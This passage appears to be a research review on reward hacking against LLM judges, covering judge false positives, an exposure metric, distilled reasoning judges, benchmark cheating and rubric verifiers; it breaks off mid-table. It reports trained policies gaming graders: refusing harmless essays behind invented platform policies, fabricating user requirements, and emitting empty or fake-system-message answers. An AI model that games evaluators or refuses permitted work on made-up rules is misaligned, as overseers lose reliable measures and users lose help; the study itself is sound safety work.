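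The clean record could also be luck. If one run in 12 goes wrong by chance, 12 clean runs in a row would happen about 35% of the time, and only a streak of 35 or more would have a probability below 5%. Su doesn't say how many clean runs there have been. The new judge also grades both training and evaluation, so a policy that slowly learned to exploit it would appear to be making ordinary progress.

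## Predicting which flaw in a judge a policy will exploit

Su discovered the judge's weakness only after a policy had learned to exploit it. Developers would rather find such weaknesses before training. An easy first test is whether the judge accepts answers with no content, as many judges do.

### Empty answers that judges accept

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, also found the problem by accident. They were training a policy with the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the verifier, which compared each answer with a reference answer. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only generic phrases that would normally introduce a solution, but the verifier kept accepting them.

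Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty answers to a range of judges, on five sets of questions. Four of the ten were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were opening phrases in various languages. These are some of the false-positive rates:

| Judge | Average | Worst case (one answer, one question set) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
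| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this. On normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.88 compared with 0.90. Choosing a larger judge doesn't reliably help. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low false-positive rates and good agreement with human graders, but false-positive rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

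Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt cut the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty answers on grade-school maths from 87.6% to zero. A plausible reason is that a judge that sees the question solves it, finds that its own solution matches the reference, and accepts the answer even though the policy gave no solution. On general reasoning questions, the same change lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Retraining worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them all as incorrect, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture accepted 0.1% of the empty answers and still agreed with people as well as GPT-4o did.

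### The more accurate verifier fails

Knowing what a judge accepts was not enough to predict what happened in training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with GRPO. Hand-written rules checked each answer first, and a language model then rechecked the ones they rejected, because rules often miss correct answers in an unexpected format.

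They tried two versions of this second verifier: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, and a copy they had fine-tuned for verification. The fine-tuned copy was more accurate. It accepted 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, compared with 49% for the original, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

After about 450 training steps, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy fell. The policy had started answering with a single symbol or a long string of gibberish, and its accuracy on maths benchmarks collapsed. Training with the original verifier caused no such problem, and its best checkpoint averaged 57.3% on the benchmarks, compared with 55.6% for the fine-tuned verifier and 55.0% for the rules alone.

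The original verifier could also be fooled. Huang and colleagues tested both verifiers on 471 problems with 13 kinds of empty or manipulative answer. The original accepted 23.6% of lone symbols and 20.8% of gibberish, while the fine-tuned copy accepted 29.5% and 10.6%. Someone who saw only the gibberish figures would have wrongly predicted that the original was the riskier verifier. Huang and colleagues suggested that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the original.

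### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a simpler explanation. GRPO can reinforce a pattern only if the policy sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They therefore multiply the two rates. A pattern's exposure is the number of rewarded answers of that kind to expect in one training step, given the policy at the start of training:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate on it

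Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. Pattern A appears in 4% of them and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so A produces about 256 × 0.04 × 0.6 = 6.1 rewarded answers per step. Pattern B appears in only 1% of answers but the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so B produces about 256 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 2.3. The judge is worse at spotting B, but A should spread first because training reinforces it more often. Random errors by the judge would not favor any pattern in this way.

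To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues collected 14 known patterns, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues. The patterns include lone symbols, gibberish, opening phrases, bare verdicts wrapped in markup, text that imitates a system message, and claims, with no working shown, that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues' policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced one of these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so no pattern could have been rewarded often enough to spread within a short run.

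They therefore planted the patterns. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with answers that contained the patterns. Each pattern appeared in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples (6, 24 or 80 answers). They made three starting policies this way and rotated the percentages so that every pattern got each one once. This kept a pattern's frequency unrelated to how easily it fooled a judge. They then measured the frequencies by sampling 4,000 answers from each starting policy on each set of problems, and recorded every exposure before training.

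The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four judges each graded all three starting policies on both hard and easy problems, for a total of 24 runs. Three more judges graded nine runs on hard problems only, and the last three runs were controls with nothing planted. Every run lasted 300 GRPO steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that fit the pattern and that the judge accepted rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks on held-out problems.

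### What the policy exploited first

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and starting frequency. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 runs and the highest starting frequency in two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither measure.

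This is a strong result, but the 12 runs came from only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. The false-positive rate alone was also a good guide to whether the policy would exploit a pattern at all. When one exploited and one unexploited pattern were picked at random from the 24 runs with the four main judges, the exploited one had the higher exposure 97.4% of the time and the higher false-positive rate 93.7% of the time. Exposure improves most on the false-positive rate in predicting which of several bad flaws the policy will exploit first.

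It also helps to explain the puzzle that Huang and colleagues left unsolved. Lyu and colleagues used the same two verifiers and found that the fine-tuned one accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems and an opening phrase on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. They trained the same starting policies against each verifier on hard problems. The policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs, but exploited the original in only one of three. That run was also the only one of the three with the original verifier in which any pattern's exposure had passed 1.92, the lowest level at which a pattern took off in any main run.

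The earlier probes hid this difference because they averaged over many strings of the same kind. A policy learns to write particular strings, and the acceptance rate for one string differed from the average for its kind by up to 67 points. This explanation probably also applies to the runs by Huang and colleagues, although those runs used a larger policy with nothing planted in it.

Exposure also gave a rough idea of timing. If x is the exposure, the first exploitation came at about step

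t = 281 / x^1.03

which would be step 43 for pattern A above and step 119 for pattern B. The fit is loose, with a 90% window that runs from about half the predicted step to nearly twice it. The cut-off of 1.92, set with the four main judges, correctly predicted whether the policy would exploit anything in eight of the nine runs with the other three.

A policy will probably still exploit a flaw with low exposure, but more slowly. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect rewarded a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for using a particular word in its stories, without telling the model. A word that started in 7.8% of stories reached half of them in 11 steps, and one that started in 1.6% took 18. A word that started in 0.16% had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still spreading.

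### Two planted patterns

In the main runs, planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than any real dataset is likely to contain. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more with only two patterns each, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They chose the pairs so that the more frequent pattern was the one that the judge accepted less often. For each pattern, the table gives its share of the starting policy's answers, the judge's false-positive rate on it, and its exposure:

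| Higher-exposure pattern | Other pattern | Predicted step | Actual step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority: 2.13%, 61%, 3.33 | Unsupported claim of correctness: 0.59%, 90%, 1.35 | 82 | 60 |
| Claim of authority: 2.16%, 61%, 3.37 | Unsupported claim of correctness: 0.39%, 90%, 0.89 | 81 | 50 |
| Lone symbol: 2.46%, 69%, 4.33 | Opening phrase: 0.66%, 86%, 1.46 | 62 | 40 |
| Lone symbol: 2.58%, 69%, 4.55 | Opening phrase: 0.56%, 86%, 1.24 | 59 | 40 |
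| Unsupported claim of correctness: 1.40%, 90%, 3.23 | Fake system message: 1.87%, 30%, 1.43 | 84 | 60 |
| Unsupported claim of correctness: 1.59%, 90%, 3.66 | Fake system message: 2.02%, 30%, 1.55 | 74 | 50 |

The policy exploited the higher-exposure pattern first in all six runs. Ranking the patterns by false-positive rate would have given the wrong answer in the first four runs, and ranking them by frequency would have given the wrong answer in the last two. Each run had its own starting policy, so these six runs are better evidence than six of the main runs. Exploitation took off earlier than predicted in all six, though within the 90% window, so the timing formula may not transfer well to other mixtures.

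To simulate a developer fixing one flaw, Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a rule that always rejected one pattern, and recorded new predictions for each run. Exposure predicted the exploited pattern correctly in three of the four runs and the false-positive rate in none, though they had picked runs in which the two measures disagreed. When they blocked the pattern that fooled the judge most often, the policy kept exploiting the different pattern it had used before. When they blocked the pattern it had used, it switched to another within 10 or 20 extra steps. Patching one flaw at a time may therefore help a developer very little.

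### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the policy at the start, so it can't predict what happens once the policy has changed. In three of the first four runs in the table, the other pattern began rising sharply 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first did, and had replaced it by step 300.

This happens because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. Suppose the lone symbol now fills nearly every group. The judge accepts it 69% of the time, so the average reward in a group is about 0.69, and another lone symbol does no better than average. An opening phrase that the judge accepts 86% of the time beats that average by 0.17, so training now favours it, as long as the policy still writes it occasionally. In the fourth run, the other pattern had disappeared from the policy's answers before this could happen.

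Two main runs and one of the runs with a blocked pattern also had a takeover. In all six cases, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first. The false-positive rate therefore matters more for predicting where a long run will end up than the results for the first exploit suggest.

### Why only hard prompts

In the main runs, the policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It did not exploit the judge on easy problems, which the original policy had solved five to seven times, even for patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems, the policy exploited the judge on the hard set but not on the easy one. The reverse never happened.

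The GRPO advantage formula shows why. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and about 65% of answers to easy ones. These are the resulting advantages, with averages for two patterns that fool the judge only some of the time:

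| | Hard (q = 20%) | Easy (q = 65%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answer | +1.87 | +0.69 |
| Rejected answer | −0.47 | −1.27 |
| Pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time | +0.94 | −0.10 |
| Pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time | +1.64 | +0.49 |

On easy problems, the policy's ordinary attempts usually succeed, so a trick that works 60% of the time is worse than solving the problem, and training makes it rarer. On hard problems, the same trick is three times as reliable as an honest attempt. The effect doesn't depend much on dividing by the standard deviation, since without it an accepted answer would still get 0.80 on a hard problem and 0.35 on an easy one.

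The same reasoning explains the one wrong prediction in the runs with a blocked pattern. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it already accepted 26% of the policy's answers, so the reward barely reinforced the pattern. Lyu and colleagues also tried a second score that replaces the false-positive rate with the expected advantage. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns in 99.3% of pairs, compared with 97.4% for exposure. The improvement came mainly from lower scores for patterns on easy problems.

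By this arithmetic, a pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time should still spread on easy problems, but more slowly, so a run longer than 300 steps might give a different result. The hard and easy sets also came from different mixtures of sources, which could explain part of the gap.

Prime Intellect found that easy tasks can be risky too. Its model received part of its reward for following writing instructions and part for using the hidden word. The word appeared in half the answers after 38 steps when the instructions were nearly impossible to satisfy, after 47 to 51 steps when they were trivially easy, and after 58 to 77 when they were moderately difficult. The result probably differs from the maths experiments because a story can both follow the instructions and contain the word, whereas an empty answer to a maths problem has to compete with a correct one. When every story already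 follows the instructions, only the word affects which one earns more reward.

The order of training prompts by difficulty also seems to matter. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs on coding problems with deliberate loopholes. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, made cheating dominant sooner than many other orders did. Deng et al. suggest this happens because the hard problems are left for later, when few correct answers compete with the cheating.

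### From planted patterns to real training

The evidence for exposure comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on maths problems with whole-number answers. The researchers knew the patterns in advance, and the policy wrote them only because the researchers had planted them. In the three control runs, where no patterns were planted, the policy did not exploit any flaw in the judge.

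However, fine-tuning data can plant such behaviour by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini solve about 16,000 arithmetic puzzles in a setting where it could also tamper with the test program. They kept the solutions that passed the test, as developers often do, and 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters didn't learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but after fine-tuning on this data, they cheated in 80% to 90% of answers at the peak of training. In smaller models, a larger share of cheating examples made cheating appear sooner. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar trend with dose, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

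A larger run may not need planted patterns. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers per step, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues did. If their policy had written one of the patterns only once in 9,200 answers, the smaller policy's natural rate, it would still have written about 400 such answers by step 450. The totals aren't directly comparable, because each answer counts for less in a bigger batch, but a rate that looks negligible in a small test may matter in a long training run.

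Exposure is probably also more useful for ranking flaws within one run than for comparing runs. Deng and colleagues found that a policy that cheated more often before training sometimes took longer to cheat in most of its answers. Sampling more answers per prompt could lead to cheating sooner, and runs with identical settings also varied. All the patterns in a single run share the same settings, which removes most of this variation.

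Newer judges may have fewer of these flaws. Of two Qwen models released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone symbol on 84.7% of problems but rarely accepted any other pattern. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems. Lyu and colleagues didn't train against Qwen3.8-27B because its highest exposure was below 0.17.

None of the 14 patterns resembles the long answers with invented context that fooled GPT-4o in Su's run. Researchers can calculate exposure only for patterns someone has thought of, and they can't find the missing ones in the training logs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proved that the prompts, answers and verdicts from a run look exactly the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong.

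One way to look for unknown patterns is to have the starting policy answer questions with known answers and then read the wrong answers that the judge accepts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) recommends checking whether the model already gives such answers across many prompts. The sample has to be large. Before training, Su's judge accepted only one of the 138 answers that lacked the reference, too few to reveal a pattern. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers, about 5% of what the policy writes in one of their training runs. A pattern that never appears in a sample of that size probably makes up less than 0.075% of the policy's answers.

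## Judges that reason before scoring, and the policies they train

Most of the judges in the experiments so far gave a verdict almost immediately. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and judges built from them do better on tests of judging. These judges might therefore be harder to fool when their scores serve as the reward, which would matter most for open-ended requests, such as essays and advice, that have no answer key. Researchers at Meta and Yale University tested whether they were in March 2026. Policies trained with their reasoning judges also fooled a much larger judge whose scores had never been used to train them.

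### A gold judge with two jobs

The experiment applies Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large "gold" model stands in for people, to LLM judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. The procedure had four steps:

1. The gold judge scored a large set of answers from 0 to 9.
2. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce these scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only the number. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, which is called distillation. They then went through GRPO, with rewards for agreeing with its scores.
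3. Each small judge supplied the reward for training policies, which started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.
4. During training, both the small judge and the gold judge scored the policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

The gold judge's scores were the reference measure. In the judging prompt, the researchers also instructed the judge to check whether an answer was written to manipulate the score and, if so, to treat it as very poor. They added this rule after seeing such answers in earlier runs.

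### Non-reasoning judges fail at every size

Every policy trained by a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking it. Most of these policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

Two common remedies also failed to prevent hacking. The researchers tried four weights for a KL penalty, from 0.001 to 0.1, and the policy hacked the 14-billion-parameter judge at every weight. They also had the gold judge write a rubric for each prompt, which the small judge used both in training and when grading the policy. The rubrics made the judge more accurate, but the policies still hacked it.

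A later experiment found much the same on a task with known answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school maths. The judges saw no reference solution and answered yes or no without writing out their reasoning. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose by more than 4 points. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate for the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

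Wang also trained both policies with a reward for correct answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' scores were the reason it hadn't improved under them. The smaller policy made no clear gain with this reward either, so its flat scores under the better judges are weak evidence against those judges.

Larger judges again accepted fewer wrong answers, but only within a model family. Late in the smaller policy's training, the Qwen2.5 judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters accepted 99%, 86% and 47% of its wrong answers, respectively. Llama and OLMo judges of about the same size as the largest Qwen judge accepted 76% and 89%.

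### Agreement before training

A developer would normally choose a judge by testing it on a fixed set of answers. The Meta and Yale researchers measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge before any policy trained against it. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is 100 for a perfect match on the scale used here:

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
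|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | High |

Agreement did not predict the policies' gold scores among these six judges. The judge with the highest agreement produced policies with low gold scores, while the distilled 4B judge produced high-scoring policies despite agreeing less than either 14B judge.

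A test on fixed answers can probably weed out poor judges, but it may not be able to rank good ones. Before training, Wang measured how often each off-the-shelf judge rated a correct answer above a wrong one. The rates ranged from 68% to 89%, and the better judges tended to end up less badly fooled (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a wide interval from −0.94 to −0.14). By contrast, the six judges in the table had all trained on the same gold judge's labels and finished within five points of each other.

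A judge's rewards have to distinguish between answers in the same group, and its accuracy doesn't measure that. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge did well on a fixed set of answers. But in eight groups of four answers saved at step 800, its rewards within each group were nearly constant, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge of the same type kept more variation and trained a policy that GPT-4o rated higher.

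Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found a similar mismatch. They had judges apply rubrics by either marking each criterion true or false or giving a rating from 0 to 10. With the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false judgments in all four settings tested, but training on ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produced fewer ties, so GRPO could rank more of the answers.

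### Refusals that scored 9

The policies trained by the distilled reasoning judges also approached the maximum training score. This time their gold scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The gold scores came from a reference judge 15 to 30 times the size of the training judges, which scored responses to new prompts. Judged by these scores alone, the training was a success.

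When the researchers read the answers, they found that the Llama policy trained by the 4B judge had learned to refuse requests. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, it wrote that the platform's policy did not allow it to write text. It then added a line suggesting that the answer was over, a note praising the refusal as correct and clearly explained, and an invented policy, tailored to the request, that banned essays, personal development plans and 350-word texts. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its answers and found that it used this approach consistently.

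The gold judge treated the invented policy as real. It reasoned that refusing was right because the policy disallowed the essay, found no adversarial content, and gave the answer a 9. Judges have to allow for refusals, since some requests should be refused, but here the only evidence of the policy was the answer being graded.

OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b to give its developers' instructions priority over instructions in other text. The researchers also rewrote the judging prompt several times, changing its structure and adding rules against this trick, but the gold judge still missed it.

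### Another judge and another benchmark

The exploit also worked on a judge that had played no part in the experiment. Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, differs from the training setup in three ways: its prompts are of a different kind, its judge compares two answers instead of scoring one, and the judge in this test was GPT-4.1. The researchers ran the Llama policy on its 250 creative-writing prompts and its 500 "hard" prompts, which are mostly technical. They also ran a second Llama policy, trained by an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. These scores include the benchmark's correction for style:

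| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by the pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by the scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

An 8-billion-parameter model that refuses to write essays outscored Gemini 2.5 at creative writing and finished more than 50 points ahead of Nemotron, a tuned Llama almost nine times as large. Without the style correction, the policy trained by the pairwise judge scored 99.2% and 97.2% on the two sets, higher than o3 on both. The policies that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did not transfer as well, which the researchers attributed to differences between the starting models.

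In the pairwise setup, each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always one half and can't be used to measure progress. The researchers instead measured progress by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. Training took about six times as long as with a scoring judge because there were so many pairs to compare.

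This policy did attempt the task, but it also rewrote the user's request. One user wanted a Python script that saves a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy wrote a script, followed it with many lines announcing the end of the text, and then restated the request with extra requirements, such as two specific headings and the word "done" at the end. Its own answer met all of them. GPT-4.1 treated these as the user's requirements and marked down the competing answer, a documented script by OpenAI's o3-mini, for not meeting them. The winning script probably wouldn't run, because it calls a function that its video library doesn't seem to have.

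People had built exploits like this by hand before. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" that gave the same uninformative response to every question. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. It also scored 83.0 on an earlier version of Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

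The null model's win rate was less than 1% when its text only asked the judge for a good grade. The text that worked imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, so that the judge could no longer identify which answers it was comparing. An automated search then improved the text using the judge's replies, without access to the benchmark's questions. The null model's raw win rate was 76.9%, and the correction for length raised it further because the text was short.

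Zheng and colleagues deliberately wrote text to cheat and tested it on the same GPT-4 model that judged the benchmarks. The Llama policies learned similar tricks through ordinary reinforcement learning, without anyone trying to cheat and without any scores from GPT-4.1.

### What distillation passes on

The researchers also varied how they made the reasoning judges. When they skipped distillation and trained the judge only with GRPO, the training judge's scores again rose while the gold judge's did not. Using Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning gave only limited gold gains. Distillation didn't always work either. With the distilled 1.7B judge, the policies' gold scores peaked higher than with its non-reasoning counterpart but then declined.

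They also distilled 8B judges from shorter versions of the gold judge's reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning (tokens) | Agreement with the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high training scores sooner but hacked the judge more severely. Training with the medium-effort judge led to better gold scores, especially for the Qwen2.5 policy, though on average they were lower than with the high-effort judge.

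The researchers conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential and that more reasoning effort is crucial for training stronger policies. But "stronger" here means a higher gold score, and the policies with the highest gold scores got them by deceiving the gold judge. The results could also mean that distillation passes on the gold judge's mistakes along with its good judgment, so a trick that works on the small judge also works on the gold judge. When a judge is trained without distillation, the policy exploits flaws that the gold judge doesn't share, so the gold score falls and the developer can see the problem.

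The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right, because people didn't rate the answers at each stage. The slow early rise in gold scores could well have been real improvement.

It is also unclear how well the refusal trick works on other judges. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the two may share weaknesses that other companies' models lack. A test with Gemini 2.5, Arena-Hard's other standard judge, would have been useful, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce.

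Some exploits transfer between model families, at least in maths. When Zhou regraded the self-judging Qwen policy's answers with other models, the false-positive rate rose over the first round of training from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B and from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, neither of which had been used in the training. In Wang's experiment, wrong answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges also partly fooled a Llama judge, while those that had fooled the 1.5B judge hardly did. This suggests that exploits learned against better judges may transfer further, although some of the "wrong" answers the 7B judge accepted were correct, and the scoring program had misread them.

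### When a stronger judge stands in for the truth

Many experiments treat a stronger judge's scores as the truth, including Zhu and colleagues' tests of self-rewarding, which used GPT-5. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the policy has almost certainly exploited the training judge. A rise in both scores is much weaker evidence, because the Meta and Yale results mean that the policy could have either improved or found something that fools both judges.

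Zhang and colleagues rely on this second kind of finding, and their outside grader was gpt-oss-120b itself. They tested whether a judge should write its critique before or after its verdict. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, putting the verdict first gave the best or joint-best policy in all eight comparisons. They suggest that a mistaken critique can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. The order mattered much less with gpt-oss-20b, perhaps because that model reasons before it writes either part.

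The policies in these tests were small, with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, and most of the differences were a few points or less. They may well never have learned to behave like the invented policy. The grader's scores can't rule out that they did, but reading some of the answers would be a quick check. If a policy uses a trick in 10% of its answers, 30 random answers will include at least one example 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). Counting refusals of harmless requests would have exposed the Llama policy immediately.

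How the judge reasons also matters. Zhou told a Qwen3-4B judge to recompute each maths answer and reject it if uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, it accepted only 1.2%. Both figures come from 128 questions. A judge that solves each problem independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which is about 7% for this judge. The 71.9% rate means the answer being checked influenced the judge's recomputation.

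The same thing can happen on open-ended tasks. For hard prompts, Arena-Hard already instructs the judge to write its own answer first. In the screenshot example, GPT-4.1 wrote one, but it followed the invented requirements and reproduced the policy's script almost line for line. To produce an independent answer, a judge would have to write it from the user's original request before seeing the policy's text.

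Zhou tried this stricter version on maths, using the judge's blind solution as the training reward, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. In a separate test on code, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge did slightly worse when it had to commit to a solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. The method also needs a final answer that can be matched exactly. Two good essays on the same subject may share almost no sentences, so a judge can't tell whether the policy's essay is good by matching it against one the judge wrote.

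## Rubric grading in medicine and science

Medical advice and scientific explanations rarely have a single final answer for a judge to check against, so developers often give the judge a rubric instead. Each criterion is fairly specific, which should leave less room for error than a single score for overall quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI tested how well such rubrics work in training. They found that verifiers credit criteria that the answers don't meet, and that answers can get worse even while they meet more of the criteria.

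### The reward formula

Each criterion k has a weight w_k. The verifier returns a verdict g_k, which is 1 if it finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. A rubric can also give negative weights to faults, and an answer then earns the points by avoiding the fault. The reward is

R = [ Σ w_k g_k + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) ] / Σ |w_k|

where the first sum covers the positive weights, the second the negative ones, and the third all of them. The weights in these experiments were all positive, so R was simply the share of the total weight that the verifier credited.

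Suppose a parent asks what to do about a six-week-old baby with a fever, and the rubric (invented here) has three criteria:

- Weight 5: says that a baby this young with a temperature of 38°C or more needs urgent medical care.
- Weight 3: explains how to take the baby's temperature and which reading counts as a fever.
- Weight 2: advises against giving medicine without asking a doctor, and explains why.

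An answer that states the urgent advice clearly but omits the rest earns 5/10 = 0.5. A vaguer answer might mention that fevers in babies can be serious, that it's worth checking the temperature, and that parents should be careful with medicines. It touches on all three criteria without meeting any. A strict verifier would score it 0, but a lenient one would score it 1.0, and GRPO would then train the policy towards the vague answer.

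A third answer might explain the thermometer and the medicines perfectly but never mention urgent care. It would also earn 0.5, and in this case the verifier's grading would be correct.

### Two verifiers and a panel

The rubrics came from a public dataset that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *RubricHub*. Language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote the criteria, which average more than 30 per medical prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and one with gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge in the Meta and Yale experiment.

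A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, for evaluation only. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, where it wrongly credited nearly a fifth of all criteria. But GPT-4o-mini is much cheaper to run, and cheap verifiers have been adequate for training in some other experiments.

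### Credits that the panel rejects

A rising reward can mean better answers, more mistakes by the verifier, or both. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier had only just begun to credit. They compared each checkpoint with the one 25 steps earlier and computed

exploitation rate = Σ w N J / Σ w N

where w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the verifier credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Suppose the verifier newly credits criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. The whole panel rejects the last one, and two of its three members reject the second. Only the last counts, so the rate is 2/10, or 20%.

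| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A larger policy did not help. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier in medicine, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel scored their answers higher overall.

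The exploitation rate counts only verdicts that have changed, so it can rise simply because real improvement has slowed. Suppose a policy has stopped changing, and at every checkpoint the verifier credits a random 10% of 1,000 unmet criteria. Each time, about 90 of these 100 credits will be new. If the verifier always credits the criteria that the answers do meet, none of those credits will be new, so the exploitation rate will be 100% even though the policy has learned nothing.

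The scores themselves are better evidence of reward hacking. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's score kept rising. Scores on HealthBench, whose medical criteria physicians wrote, also declined. GPT-4.1 graded answers to the same 1,000 HealthBench prompts at each checkpoint:

| Step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with gpt-oss-120b |
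|---|---|---|
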